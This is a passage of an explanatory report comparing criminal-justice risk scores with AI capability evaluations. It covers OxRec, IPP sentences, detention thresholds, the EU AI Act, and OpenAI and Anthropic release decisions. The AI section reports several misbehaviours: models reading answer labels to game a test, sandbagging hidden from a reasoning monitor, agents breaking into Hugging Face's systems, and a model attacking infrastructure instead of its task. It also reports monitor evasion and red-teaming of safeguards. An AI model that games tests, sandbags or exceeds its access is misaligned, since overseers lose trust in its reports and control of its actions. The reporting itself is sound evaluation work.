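The service's training also encouraged officers to trust the score. A training podcast told them that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. It also suggested that officers who thought the risk was medium when OxRec put it at low could check whether the percentage was only a point or two below medium, and adjust their opinion accordingly. The software prompted officers for their own conclusion immediately after displaying the score. Their conclusions matched OxRec's 78% of the time in 2023 and 2024. They might often have agreed anyway, as the court in Dane County did, so this doesn't prove that they copied the score. But some of the five officers the inspectors interviewed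 said the score could settle a doubtful case.

The inspectors also found 97 published Dutch court judgments that mention an OxRec estimate. Dutch reports on men accused or convicted of sexual offences also use Static-99R, where "high" starts at a risk of about 20%, so the same word can mean very different risks in two reports.

### The model and the installation

The swapped formulas and the wrong drug weight were introduced when the model was installed. They were not in the published model, which another country could use without these errors.

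The model's designers derived its weights from Swedish prisoners held between 2001 and 2009, but Dutch officers also apply it to people who have never been in prison, including suspects. When researchers tested it on 15,401 Dutch people before its introduction, the AUC was 0.68, lower than in Sweden, and the predicted risks were much too high. The designers lowered everyone's predicted risk by a constant factor but kept the Swedish weights. The model also uses income and a neighbourhood score, which the inspectors said could lead to indirect discrimination against people with a migration background.

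Eleven of the 13 items were defined differently in the Netherlands than in Sweden. In Sweden, for example, "employed" meant having paid work, but Dutch officers also counted volunteering and looking after children. Leaving out serious mental illness was reasonable in a whole-population study that had no data on it, but not in software that scores individuals.

The AUC of 0.68 applies to a version that Dutch officers never used, because the software with the swapped formulas was written after the validation study. A new validation was under way in December 2025, according to *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, a page in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register.

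The inspectorate told the probation service about its first findings in July 2025. The service corrected the swap that autumn but did not pause OxRec until 12 February 2026, according to Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the government's letter to parliament. At the usual rate, officers would have used it about another 25,000 times in those seven months. The government said the service waited because staff first needed new working arrangements. Officers now rely on structured judgement, with a colleague checking their work. The service intends to bring OxRec back once it has made all the improvements, and the government promised parliament an update in autumn 2026. By early October, there was no sign that use had resumed.

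Nobody knows whether the errors changed any sentence. A member of parliament asked how many violent offenders had gone free early because of them (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*). The state secretary for justice answered that nobody could establish even whether officers would have given different advice, because a human judgement can't be reconstructed afterwards. That is true of any single report, but if the service has kept the answers that officers entered, it could recalculate the scores, count how many real people had the wrong label, and see how often the officer's conclusion matched that label.

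### Newer systems in Louisiana, Michigan and Poland

Judges in Kentucky and Virginia could overrule the score, but Louisiana's parole board can't correct a wrong rating by looking at the rest of a prisoner's file. Under a 2024 law, Louisiana prisoners who are otherwise eligible for parole can get a hearing only if a score called TIGER rates them as low risk. The state's prison system originally used TIGER to decide who needed rehabilitation programmes. One man who lost his chance of a hearing was 70 years old and nearly blind. ProPublica reported in 2025 that the score relies on facts from before imprisonment, so a prisoner can't improve it through good behaviour or study.

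Michigan plans to start piloting a new instrument in its prisons on 1 December 2026. The claim that it predicts 30% better comes with no explanation of how this was measured. If the old instrument had an AUC of 0.65, for example, "30% better" could mean 0.845, which would be remarkable, or 0.695, if the 30% applies only to the old instrument's improvement on chance. It could also mean 30% fewer errors at some cut-off. The pilot could be more useful if Michigan compared decisions made with and without the new score.

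The Dutch inspectors could recognise the swapped formulas because OxRec's designers had published the correct ones. Poland has not disclosed the formula for its instrument, PSORR, so if the software had a similar fault, a prisoner's lawyer would have no published formula to check it against.

### Have the tools reduced detention or crime?

Using the scores has probably reduced detention a little in some places, but the evidence that it reduces crime is weak. Jodi Viljoen and others (2019) pooled 22 studies of what happened after courts and other agencies adopted an instrument, covering more than 1.4 million people. The odds of detention or another restrictive placement fell by 37%, and the odds of reoffending by 15%. But neither result was statistically significant after the researchers removed the studies with a high risk of bias.

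Supporters often cite New Jersey, which started using the PSA statewide in January 2017 as part of a reform that also almost abolished money bail. The number of people in its jails awaiting trial fell by about 44% between the end of 2015 and the end of 2018, but the jail population had started falling before the reform took effect. No study can separate the effect of the PSA from that of ending money bail. The PSA may also have made the reform politically possible by reassuring judges and the public, which would be a benefit in itself.

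Critics have feared that the instruments would put more people in jail and widen racial gaps. *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2021) defends the instruments against these concerns. The studies of Kentucky and Dane County support that defense on detention, since neither study found that it rose. The overrides that Albright found are less reassuring about racial gaps.

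The most direct evidence that using the scores can reduce crime comes from Pennsylvania, where the parole board began using machine-learning forecasts. Richard Berk (2017) found that the board released about as many prisoners as before but chose different ones, and that rearrests appeared to fall for both violent and non-violent offences. Berk had developed the forecasts himself, and the study was not a randomised trial, so independent researchers should repeat it.

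In a randomised trial in Philadelphia, Geoffrey Barnes and others (2010) took 1,559 people on probation whom a statistical model had rated as low risk, and assigned about half of them at random to officers with much larger caseloads, who saw them less often. Over the following year, the two groups faced new charges at about the same rate. Using the scores let the city supervise these people less without any detectable harm and gave its officers more time for everyone else, though it didn't prevent any crime.

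## How likely must future violence be before the law may confine someone?

Philadelphia's probation service used low risk scores to decide whom to see less often, so a wrong prediction did little harm. Locking someone up needs a much stronger reason. A risk score gives only the chance of violence, and most preventive detention laws don't set how high that chance must be, so a court that relies on a score has to decide this too.

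### Weighing the two harms

One way to set a threshold is to compare the harm that confinement prevents with the harm it does. Let p be the chance that a person commits an offence during the time he would be locked up, H the harm of that offence, and C the harm of locking him up. If confinement always prevents the offence, it does more good than harm only when:

p × H > C, or equivalently p > C / H

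Suppose a month in jail is half as bad as suffering a certain kind of assault. A court should then detain someone for a month only if he is more than 50% likely to commit such an assault in that month.

The 50% threshold comes from comparing jail with doing nothing. Suppose that electronic monitoring does a tenth as much harm as jail and prevents 40% of the assaults. Compared with monitoring, jail then prevents only the remaining 60% and does additional harm equal to nine-tenths of C, so the threshold rises to 75%.

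Measuring C against H is the difficult part. Economists usually convert harms into money, but a dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. Stevenson and Mayson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* (2022), instead asked people to imagine themselves as both prisoner and victim and say, for example, whether they would rather spend a month in jail or be burgled. The median respondent considered a day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault.

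By these answers, detaining Daniel, the invented 20-year-old with a violence flag, could do 40 times as much harm as it prevents. If his risk is 10%, the rate for flagged people in Harris County, and his case takes four months, detaining him would do as much harm as four aggravated assaults and prevent a tenth of one. Stevenson and Mayson reached the same ratio with COMPAS. In one validation study, 2.5% of the highest-risk group were rearrested for a violent offence within a month, so a court would have to jail 40 of them for a month each to prevent one such offence.

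On these values, a month in jail is justified only if an assault is practically certain, though a shorter stay requires a lower chance. In *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, a summary of their work for general readers in The Appeal, Mayson and Stevenson suggest that a court might be justified in jailing someone for two weeks if he had a 50% chance of committing a serious assault in that time. By the same arithmetic, jailing him for one day would require about a 3% chance of a serious assault that day. Pollanen cites their work as putting the threshold well above 50%, which is right for detention lasting a month but not for one day.

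One weakness of the survey is that respondents had to imagine jail and crime, and many had experienced neither. But nearly a third said that they or a loved one had been incarcerated, and their median answers were almost the same as everyone else's. Arrest figures also miss some violence, but even if Daniel's risk were twice as high, detaining him would still do 20 times as much harm as it prevented.

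A bigger problem is that some violence is far worse than a typical aggravated assault. If being murdered is as bad as 40 years in jail, detaining someone for a month prevents as much harm as it does when his risk of committing murder that month is one in 480, or about 0.2%. Of the men the Ministry of Justice's model flagged, 18% were convicted of serious violence within nine years, an average of about 0.17% a month. Even if all those offences had been murders, detaining the men would have done slightly more harm than it prevented, and many of the victims survived. So the conclusion probably holds for groups picked out by a score, but it may not hold for a man who has bought a gun and named his target.

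Stevenson and Mayson gave the detainee's welfare the same weight as the victim's because American law forbids punishment before conviction. To justify jailing Daniel on the figures above, a court would have to give his suffering less than a fortieth of the weight it gives a victim's. Almost 500,000 people are in American jails awaiting trial on any given day. Stevenson and Mayson suspect that courts do discount these people's welfare without saying so. They concede that giving both equal weight can seem unjust when the arrested person has credibly threatened someone.

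### Does a conviction change what someone is owed?

Many people would object to detaining Daniel even if the sums favoured it, because he would lose his liberty for something he hadn't done. In Britain, philosophers and criminologists argued about this in the early 1980s, after a working party led by the sociologist Jean Floud proposed longer, "protective" sentences for some people who had done grave harm. Floud and Warren Young set out the case in *Dangerousness and Criminal Justice* (1981). It runs roughly as follows:

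- Everyone starts with a right to be presumed harmless, so the state may not lock up ordinary citizens because of a prediction.
- Someone who has deliberately done grave harm loses that right.
- If he may do it again, somebody has to bear the risk of a mistake. Either he stays in prison, perhaps needlessly, or he goes free and a stranger may get hurt.
- It is fairer to put that risk on him than on the stranger.

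Anthony Bottoms and Roger Brownsword replied in *The Dangerousness Debate after the Floud Report* (1982) that a prisoner who has served the sentence he deserved has the same right to liberty as anyone else. They thought the state could override that right only if he posed a "vivid danger", which depended on how serious the harm would be, how soon and how often it was likely to happen, and how certain the prediction was.

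The two sides disagree about why a conviction matters. If it matters as evidence of danger, it is often weak evidence, since only 26% of Swedes with a first violent conviction went on to a third. If it matters because the offender has forfeited a right, Floud's side has to explain why he doesn't regain that right after serving the sentence he deserved. Confinement also doesn't just move a risk from a stranger to the person who created it. If a court holds ten people to prevent one assault, nine people who would have hurt nobody suffer a certain loss.

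Floud's argument doesn't reach people awaiting trial at all, because nobody has convicted them of the current charge. Sandra Mayson took up their case in *Dangerous Defendants* (2018). Imagine that Daniel has a neighbour with exactly the same risk of violence whom the police have never arrested. No court could jail the neighbour. Mayson asked what entitles the state to jail Daniel, and she found the usual answers inadequate:

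- He is probably guilty. But the state may not punish him for that before a trial.
- An arrest is a sign of danger. But the instrument has already counted the arrest, and the two men's risks are still equal.
- He is already in custody, so detaining him is easy. But convenience doesn't reduce his right to liberty.

She concluded that a defendant's risk should justify detention only if the same risk would justify detaining someone who had not been charged. Few people would want the state to meet this standard by also detaining dangerous people who haven't been charged. A better reply is that a charge sometimes creates an extra danger, for example by giving the defendant a motive to silence a witness. That would justify detaining defendants who have such a motive, rather than everyone with a high risk score.

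### Would abandoning prediction be better?

Bernard Harcourt argued in *Against Prediction* (2007) that profiling can increase crime. Police who concentrate on one group have less time for everyone else, so the profiled group may offend less and others more. The net effect depends on how strongly each group responds. If two groups each commit 1,000 offences a year, and extra policing cuts the profiled group's offences by 5% while lighter policing raises the other's by 10%, the total rises by 50. Harcourt thought that profiled groups might well respond less to policing, for instance because they have fewer lawful ways to earn money, but there was little direct evidence either way.

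His argument is about deterrence, so it applies better to traffic stops than to jail. A detained man can't rob anyone outside, however little the threat of punishment deters him. The argument could still apply to sentencing if people with low scores knew they would receive light punishment.

Defenders of the instruments point out that judges predict danger anyway, so removing the score leaves only the judge's guess, which no one checks. John Monahan and Jennifer Skeem's *Risk Assessment in Criminal Sentencing* (2016) discusses using risk only within the range of punishments the offender deserves for the crime, for example to send a low-risk offender to a community programme. Christopher Slobogin argued in *A Jurisprudence of Dangerousness* (2003) that the state should have to prove a greater danger the more liberty it wants to take.

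Judges have always tried to predict who will be violent, and the Supreme Court relied on much the same point when it allowed the psychiatrists' testimony in *Barefoot v. Estelle*. That history is a good reason to prefer a tested score to an untested hunch where the score is more accurate, but a poor reason to confine anyone. It doesn't lower the threshold for confinement, even if neither judges nor instruments can identify the people who exceed it.

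In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor and others object generally to institutions basing decisions about people on machine-learning predictions of what each person will do. One of the seven recurring flaws they list is that a good prediction doesn't show what to do about it. A score may correctly identify the defendants most likely to miss court without showing that a text message would have got many of them there. Another flaw is that the recorded outcome differs from the one that matters, as arrest differs from crime. A third is that people can't effectively challenge a decision based on a pattern in other people's data. They argue that an institution should have to answer these objections before it uses such a system.

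Simple point scores and judges' own decisions have several of the same flaws, so those flaws don't show that a court would do better without a model. They count most heavily against confinement, because a parole board can't give back the years a person was confined because of a wrong prediction.

### What American courts have allowed

In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the US Supreme Court upheld a federal law that lets judges detain defendants before trial because of the danger they pose, but it did not say how much danger was enough. The majority reasoned that the detention was regulation rather than punishment, and that the government's interest in safety could outweigh a person's interest in liberty. It pointed to the law's limits, including a full hearing and a restriction to serious charges, and called detention before trial a "carefully limited exception".

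In *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed Kansas to confine Leroy Hendricks indefinitely after he had served his prison sentence. Hendricks had sexually abused children over several decades, and he told the jury that only his death would guarantee that he never did it again. The vote was five to four, and the Court again reasoned that the confinement was civil rather than punitive. The state had to show both that the person was dangerous and that a "mental abnormality" or personality disorder made it hard for him to control himself.

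This requirement is meant to separate people like Hendricks from ordinary offenders, who may well reoffend but whom the state must release when their sentences end. It also makes confinement depend on a diagnosis, which brings back the old idea that danger is a condition a doctor can find in someone.

*State v. Loomis* (2016) is the leading American case on risk scores. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, after prosecutors linked him to a drive-by shooting. COMPAS rated him high risk, and the judge mentioned the rating and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge a secret formula and that he was being sentenced based on what other people had done.

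The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It said judges may look at a COMPAS score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that support the sentence on their own. It also required a written warning that the formula is secret and that the scores are based on group data. These rules are hard to enforce, because a judge who has seen "high risk" on a report can always find other reasons for a long sentence, and may not know whether the label influenced the decision.

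### Standards of proof

American courts have named standards for how sure they must be. In an ordinary civil case, a claim succeeds if the judge or jury finds it more likely true than not, a standard called "preponderance of the evidence". The law in *Salerno* requires "clear and convincing" evidence that no conditions of release would reasonably protect the public. Pollanen cites a survey in which federal judges put the first standard at about 55% and the second at about 75%.

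High-risk labels that predict violence before trial are right 8 to 17% of the time by his estimate, far short of both. At a base rate of 3%, a label would need a likelihood ratio of 97 to be right 75% of the time, far above his estimate for current instruments.

Pollanen offers the comparison as an analogy, but it is imperfect because a standard of proof sets how sure a court must be of a claim, and the claim can itself be about a risk. A court could be almost certain that Daniel belongs to a group in which 10% are arrested for new violence. That would be clear and convincing evidence if the law allowed detention at a 10% risk, but far too little if the law required proof that he would be violent.

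A strict standard of proof protects people very little when the law doesn't set the level of risk. Kansas must prove beyond reasonable doubt, the highest standard, that someone like Hendricks is "likely" to reoffend. State law defines "likely" as a propensity strong enough to make him a menace to others, which a jury could take to mean almost any probability. Mayson and Stevenson therefore want legislators to specify the probability, the type of harm and the time period.

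### England's sentences without an end date

England and Wales went further than detention before trial. From 2005, a judge could sentence someone to imprisonment for public protection (IPP) if the person had committed one of a long list of offences and seemed to pose a significant risk of serious harm. At first, judges generally had to presume that risk if an adult had an earlier conviction for a listed offence. The sentence had a minimum term, often short, but no end date. After the minimum term, the prisoner stayed in prison until the Parole Board was satisfied that it was safe to release him.

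This reverses the presumption of harmlessness, because the state doesn't have to show that the prisoner is still dangerous, and any doubt counts against him. In 2024, the Board refused to release Nicholas Bidar, seven years after his minimum term ended, because it was "not satisfied" that releasing him would be safe, according to Nation.Cymru's *More than 800 prisoners still serving indefinite IPP sentences*.

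Parliament abolished the sentence in 2012, but not for people already serving it. Russell Webster, who writes about criminal justice, reports that 8,711 people received one in all. In the June counts, the number who had never been released was highest in 2012, at 6,078. By 30 September 2026 it had fallen to 832, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Offender management* (2026), so nearly one in ten of those sentenced have never been released. Another 1,415 were back in prison in June after being released and recalled, according to the Ministry's *Offender management statistics quarterly* (2026). About eight in ten of the never-released prisoners who were past their minimum term had served at least ten years beyond it.

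Christopher Brown was 18 when he set fire to two wheelie bins in Exeter. He got a minimum term of 18 months in November 2005 and was still in prison in June 2026, according to The Justice Gap's *Two prisoners still jailed 20 years after minimum tariffs expired*. The body that investigates possible miscarriages of justice has sent his case to the Court of Appeal, which overturned six such sentences in April. The argument in his case and others is that the judge gave too little weight to the offender's youth. A teenager's risk is high partly because of his age, so it doesn't reliably predict his risk at 38.

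Recall to prison can also depend on a prediction. Jake Richards, answering for the government in Parallel Parliament's *Prisoners* (2026), said that recall follows when the Probation Service decides someone's risk has risen too far to manage safely outside, and when their behaviour resembles that around the original offence.

Westminster Brief's *IPP Sentences* (2025) records that in September 2025 ministers still insisted that the Parole Board had to find each IPP prisoner safe before release. Official projections published in The Independent's *Secret prison documents shows government plan to tackle IPP scandal will fail* showed at least 520 people still waiting for a first release in March 2030. The government has since promised a law to end the sentence before the next election, but it had not explained how it would deal with individual cases, according to The Justice Gap's *‘Twenty years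 of damage’*.

The Conservatives warn that this could free up to 700 sex offenders whom the Parole Board considers unsafe, according to London Business News' *Fears as hundreds of sex offenders to be 'let loose'*. They have a point, because the Board has had many chances to release the easier cases, and those left may well be riskier than average. But the Board's refusals don't show how many of these prisoners would do serious harm, which nobody can observe while they are in prison. People who commit the same offences today get a sentence with an end date.

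### The European ban

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans using an AI system to assess the risk that a person will commit an offence if the assessment is based solely on profiling or on personality traits. Profiling means automatically processing someone's data to evaluate, for example, their behaviour or reliability. The ban does not cover systems that support a human's assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime.

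Other AI systems that help the authorities judge someone's risk of offending are legal but count as "high-risk", so they will have to meet strict requirements on matters such as data quality, transparency and human oversight. Whether a system is legal depends on how officials make the prediction, not on how often it is right. An official could lawfully use a system's score if they weighed it alongside the facts of the case, even if the system were much less accurate than a banned one that relied only on profiles.

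The word "solely" therefore matters for OxRec, the Dutch probation service's instrument. Its designers and users say that it supports the officer's judgement rather than replacing it. But if an officer simply copied the score, they would be adding no judgement of their own.

All of this applies only if OxRec is an AI system. In February 2026, the Dutch justice inspectorate decided that OxRec is a high-risk AI system, but that Static-99R and two related instruments are not AI. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* (Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, 2026) examines the inspectorate's reasoning. Under the AI Act, an AI system must infer from its input how to produce an output, such as a prediction. The inspectorate argued that OxRec meets this test because a computer derived its weights from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners, whereas people devised the scoring rules of the other three instruments.

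One objection to calling OxRec machine learning is that it uses Cox regression, a statistical method from the 1970s. People choose which facts go into the model and how they combine, and the computer only calculates the weights. A neural network can find groups in the data that nobody specified, such as young men with many convictions. But Bijlsma and colleagues point out that a common type of spam filter also only calculates weights within a fixed structure, and computer scientists call that machine learning. They also question the distinction between OxRec and Static-99R, since researchers based both on statistics about past offenders.

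Bijlsma and colleagues warn that a broad reading of the Act could cover statistical formulas that schools, banks and hospitals have used for decades, while a narrow one could exempt scores that affect whether someone goes to prison, which the Act specifically lists as high-risk. The European Commission's guidelines are closer to the broad reading but are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice will have to decide. Whatever it decides, an officer who added up a Static-99R score on paper would probably be outside the Act, because it covers only machine-based systems.

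## How do capability evaluations decide whether an AI model is released?

Companies that build the most powerful AI models also have to judge danger before harm happens. Before releasing a model, they check whether it could help someone carry out an attack, such as a biological attack or a major cyberattack. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when the tester tries to get its best performance. Developers separately test its propensity, meaning what it tends to do.

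*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and others, argues that the results of capability evaluations should guide decisions about training and release. The main developers now have written policies for this. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the Responsible Scaling Policy.

### From a feared harm to a decision

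OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its flagship model, shows how the procedure works for biological weapons. OpenAI first describes a route to serious harm and looks for the hardest step. It assumes that a novice trying to make a known pathogen would mostly get stuck in the laboratory, where much of the necessary skill comes from experience.

OpenAI then sets capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which it has said it will add safeguards or restrict release. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. It reaches the "Critical" threshold if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do all the engineering without human help.

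OpenAI can't ask novices to make a real pathogen, so it relies largely on written questions about laboratory work. For each set of questions, it chooses an "indicative threshold", usually a score that about 20% of experts would beat.

The next step is to get the model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may score badly on questions it could answer. OpenAI also reports a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, and for some tests it uses a "helpful-only" version of the model without the usual refusals. It tries different prompts and software tools too, but it describes its results as a lower bound on what the model can do, because someone else might find a better way to use it.

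These are Astra's results on the four tests for the High threshold:

| What the questions cover | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in virology experiments | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published lab procedures | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Obscure practical knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36% | 48% | 63% |

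Astra passed two of the four thresholds on its plain scores and three when refusals counted as correct. OpenAI treated Astra as High as a precaution but said laboratory studies might change that conclusion. Astra passed none of the thresholds on the four current tests for Critical. OpenAI set three of those thresholds with the help of a survey of 14 outside experts and acknowledged that choosing them was difficult.

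Scores can also be misleading in ways the refusal adjustment doesn't fix. In an older protein test, some interim versions of the model worked out how many answers were right from a label containing "single_true". A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor reading Astra's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly.

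Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may still release a model that reaches the High capability threshold once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards are needed. No test score settles whether they are sufficient, so the company's leadership makes that judgement.

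### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical cyber level

Astra's results in cybersecurity had greater consequences. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and write working attacks on them without human intervention. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

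On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Without waiting for firmer evidence, it paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and monitored every use in which the model could act on its own.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave another reason for caution. During a cyber evaluation, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks through software, had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Astra was not involved, but the incident showed that a model could do damage without a malicious user. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks and held back some larger training runs for longer.

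OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) assigned Astra the Critical level on 1 September, the first time the company had done so for any model. Part of the evidence was Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in a browser component into attacks, but Astra may have recalled some of the answers. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw OpenAI had given it but succeeded with a different one it recalled. OpenAI then built a new version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws.

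The tests on real software were more convincing. OpenAI's experts told Astra to break into a widely used browser and supervised it without giving it any ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack, but the build it attacked turned out to lack some of the protections in the public version. It adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. In a separate test, it got within 12 hours from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

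Irregular, an outside security company, got a less alarming result. According to the system card, Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's test of attacks on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved none of the seven in the "Elite" category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The results may differ partly because OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, whereas Irregular tested it without public internet access.

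OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, which committed the company to stronger safeguards. It could have argued that Astra fell just short, because the Critical definition refers to "many" hardened systems and the system card describes complete attacks on two.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, but most users can't use its strongest cyber abilities. The standard version completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration attack on a software flaw. Through Daybreak Blue, an access programme for approved security professionals, Astra completed 92%. The most advanced functions went first to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

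The decision also depended on whether the safeguards worked. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests designed to trick it into helping, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and monitors are supposed to catch the requests that Astra fails to refuse. Four private companies looked for ways around the whole system and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure, but OpenAI's own searches found some, which it said it had addressed.

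OpenAI also tested propensity with tasks based on the Hugging Face incident. In 56% of tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its assigned task, while Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's caveats, writing that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

The monitors are a weaker point. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and could evade monitors that read its reasoning if someone told it to. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Astra could follow instructions about how to write its reasoning 93% of the time, up from 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the institute had limited time and couldn't finish testing Astra as an agent, so it made no claim about whether Astra evades monitors in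 practice.

### Claude Opus 5.5 and the two weapons thresholds

Anthropic divides the risk from chemical and biological weapons in a similar way. Its CB-1 threshold covers models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making new ones, which takes rare expertise. Anthropic (2026) reported in its Transparency Hub that it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and it released the model in September. It had reached the same conclusion about an earlier model, Opus 5, in July.

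The two models still got different safeguards. Anthropic estimated that Opus 5.5 was well ahead of the cheaper Sonnet 5.5 at helping to develop new weapons, and that Sonnet 5.5 was no better at this than Opus 5. Anthropic therefore gave Opus 5.5 broader protections, which also limit biology research that could be used for good or harm. A developer can add safeguards as a model approaches a threshold.

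Anthropic evaluates its most capable models with both automated tests and tests involving human experts and participants. The automated tests include predicting the properties of RNA sequences and then designing new ones. For less capable models, Anthropic relies partly on comparison with more capable ones. It inferred that Sonnet 5.5 was below CB-2 from its conclusion that Opus 5.5 was, and it used similar reasoning for Haiku 5.5, which it tested only automatically. If Anthropic was wrong about Opus 5.5, it may have been wrong about these models too.

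Anthropic made the CB-2 judgement itself. Another of its models has had some outside scrutiny. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* assessed the public evidence and pointed out that Anthropic depends on labour-intensive evaluations. These may be closer to real research than a quiz is, but outsiders would find them slow and expensive to repeat.

In *Claude Fable 5*, a system card from June 2026, Anthropic said its decision to place Mythos 5 below CB-2 was "much less clear" than for earlier models, and that it thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

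### Who holds developers to their thresholds?

Whether Mythos 5 counted as CB-2 depended partly on wording that Anthropic had recently changed. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to company policies, the threshold used to concern helping moderately resourced teams backed by experts. Under the new wording, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. ConductAtlas linked the change to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published on 28 May.

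Anthropic called this a clarification. The new definition is more specific, but it also looks harder to meet. A model that greatly speeds up a team of experts without replacing any of them seems to fit the old description better than the new one, and Anthropic's account of Mythos 5 sounds much like that.

An earlier revision, in February 2026, went further by dropping Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A serious argument for this change is that if only the more cautious company stops, a less cautious one may build the same thing anyway. But the change makes the commitment weakest when competition is closest, which is also when a company is under the most pressure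 to skip precautions.

The revised policy also puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a fixed capability threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports covering all its models. In August 2026 it raised its estimate of the risk that a model behaves in unintended ways from "very low" to "low", because of incidents during cybersecurity testing. An overall assessment can include such evidence, which a capability threshold would miss. It also makes it harder for outsiders to tell when a company has broken its own rule, because "low" has no agreed cut-off.

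Voluntary thresholds can still change what a company does. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release because of its own framework, at some commercial cost. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, chose most of the tests and decided that its safeguards were sufficient.

Regulators have some power to intervene, mostly after release. Developers don't need the European Commission's approval to release a model, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. No US federal law requires approval before release. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and lets the state seek penalties of up to $1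 million per violation if they don't follow it. A developer can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

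## How far does the comparison between people and AI models hold?

Nobody appears to have published a detailed comparison of risk assessment instruments and the tests that AI developers run before a release, so anyone comparing them has to rely on documents written for one field or the other. Risk assessment instruments estimate what a person will do, whereas capability evaluations measure what a model can do. Daniel's violence flag meant that about one in ten people with similar scores are arrested for a new violent offense. GPT-6 Astra's 29-hour attack on a browser showed that the model could carry out such an attack when OpenAI's experts told it to try.

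Testing Daniel's capability would be pointless, because almost any healthy 20-year-old is able to injure someone. AI models more often lack the ability to do harm. A model that can't find a flaw in a browser can't exploit one, whatever its user wants. METR (2026), an American non-profit that tests AI models, gave a similar reason for concentrating on capability when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. It thinks current models' limited capability does more than their conduct to reduce the risk that people catastrophically lose control of them, though it expects conduct to matter more as models improve.

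Once a model is capable of serious harm, the danger depends on what it does unprompted and on what users ask it to do. Estimating the second requires predicting how people will behave. Testing a model on biology can't measure how many users want to make a pathogen, or how many of them would keep trying after a refusal.

### Tests of conduct are the closer match

Tests of propensity resemble risk assessment more closely. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. OpenAI's safety report on Astra put such tests under "Alignment" (how far a model's conduct matches what people intend), in a separate chapter from the capability tests.

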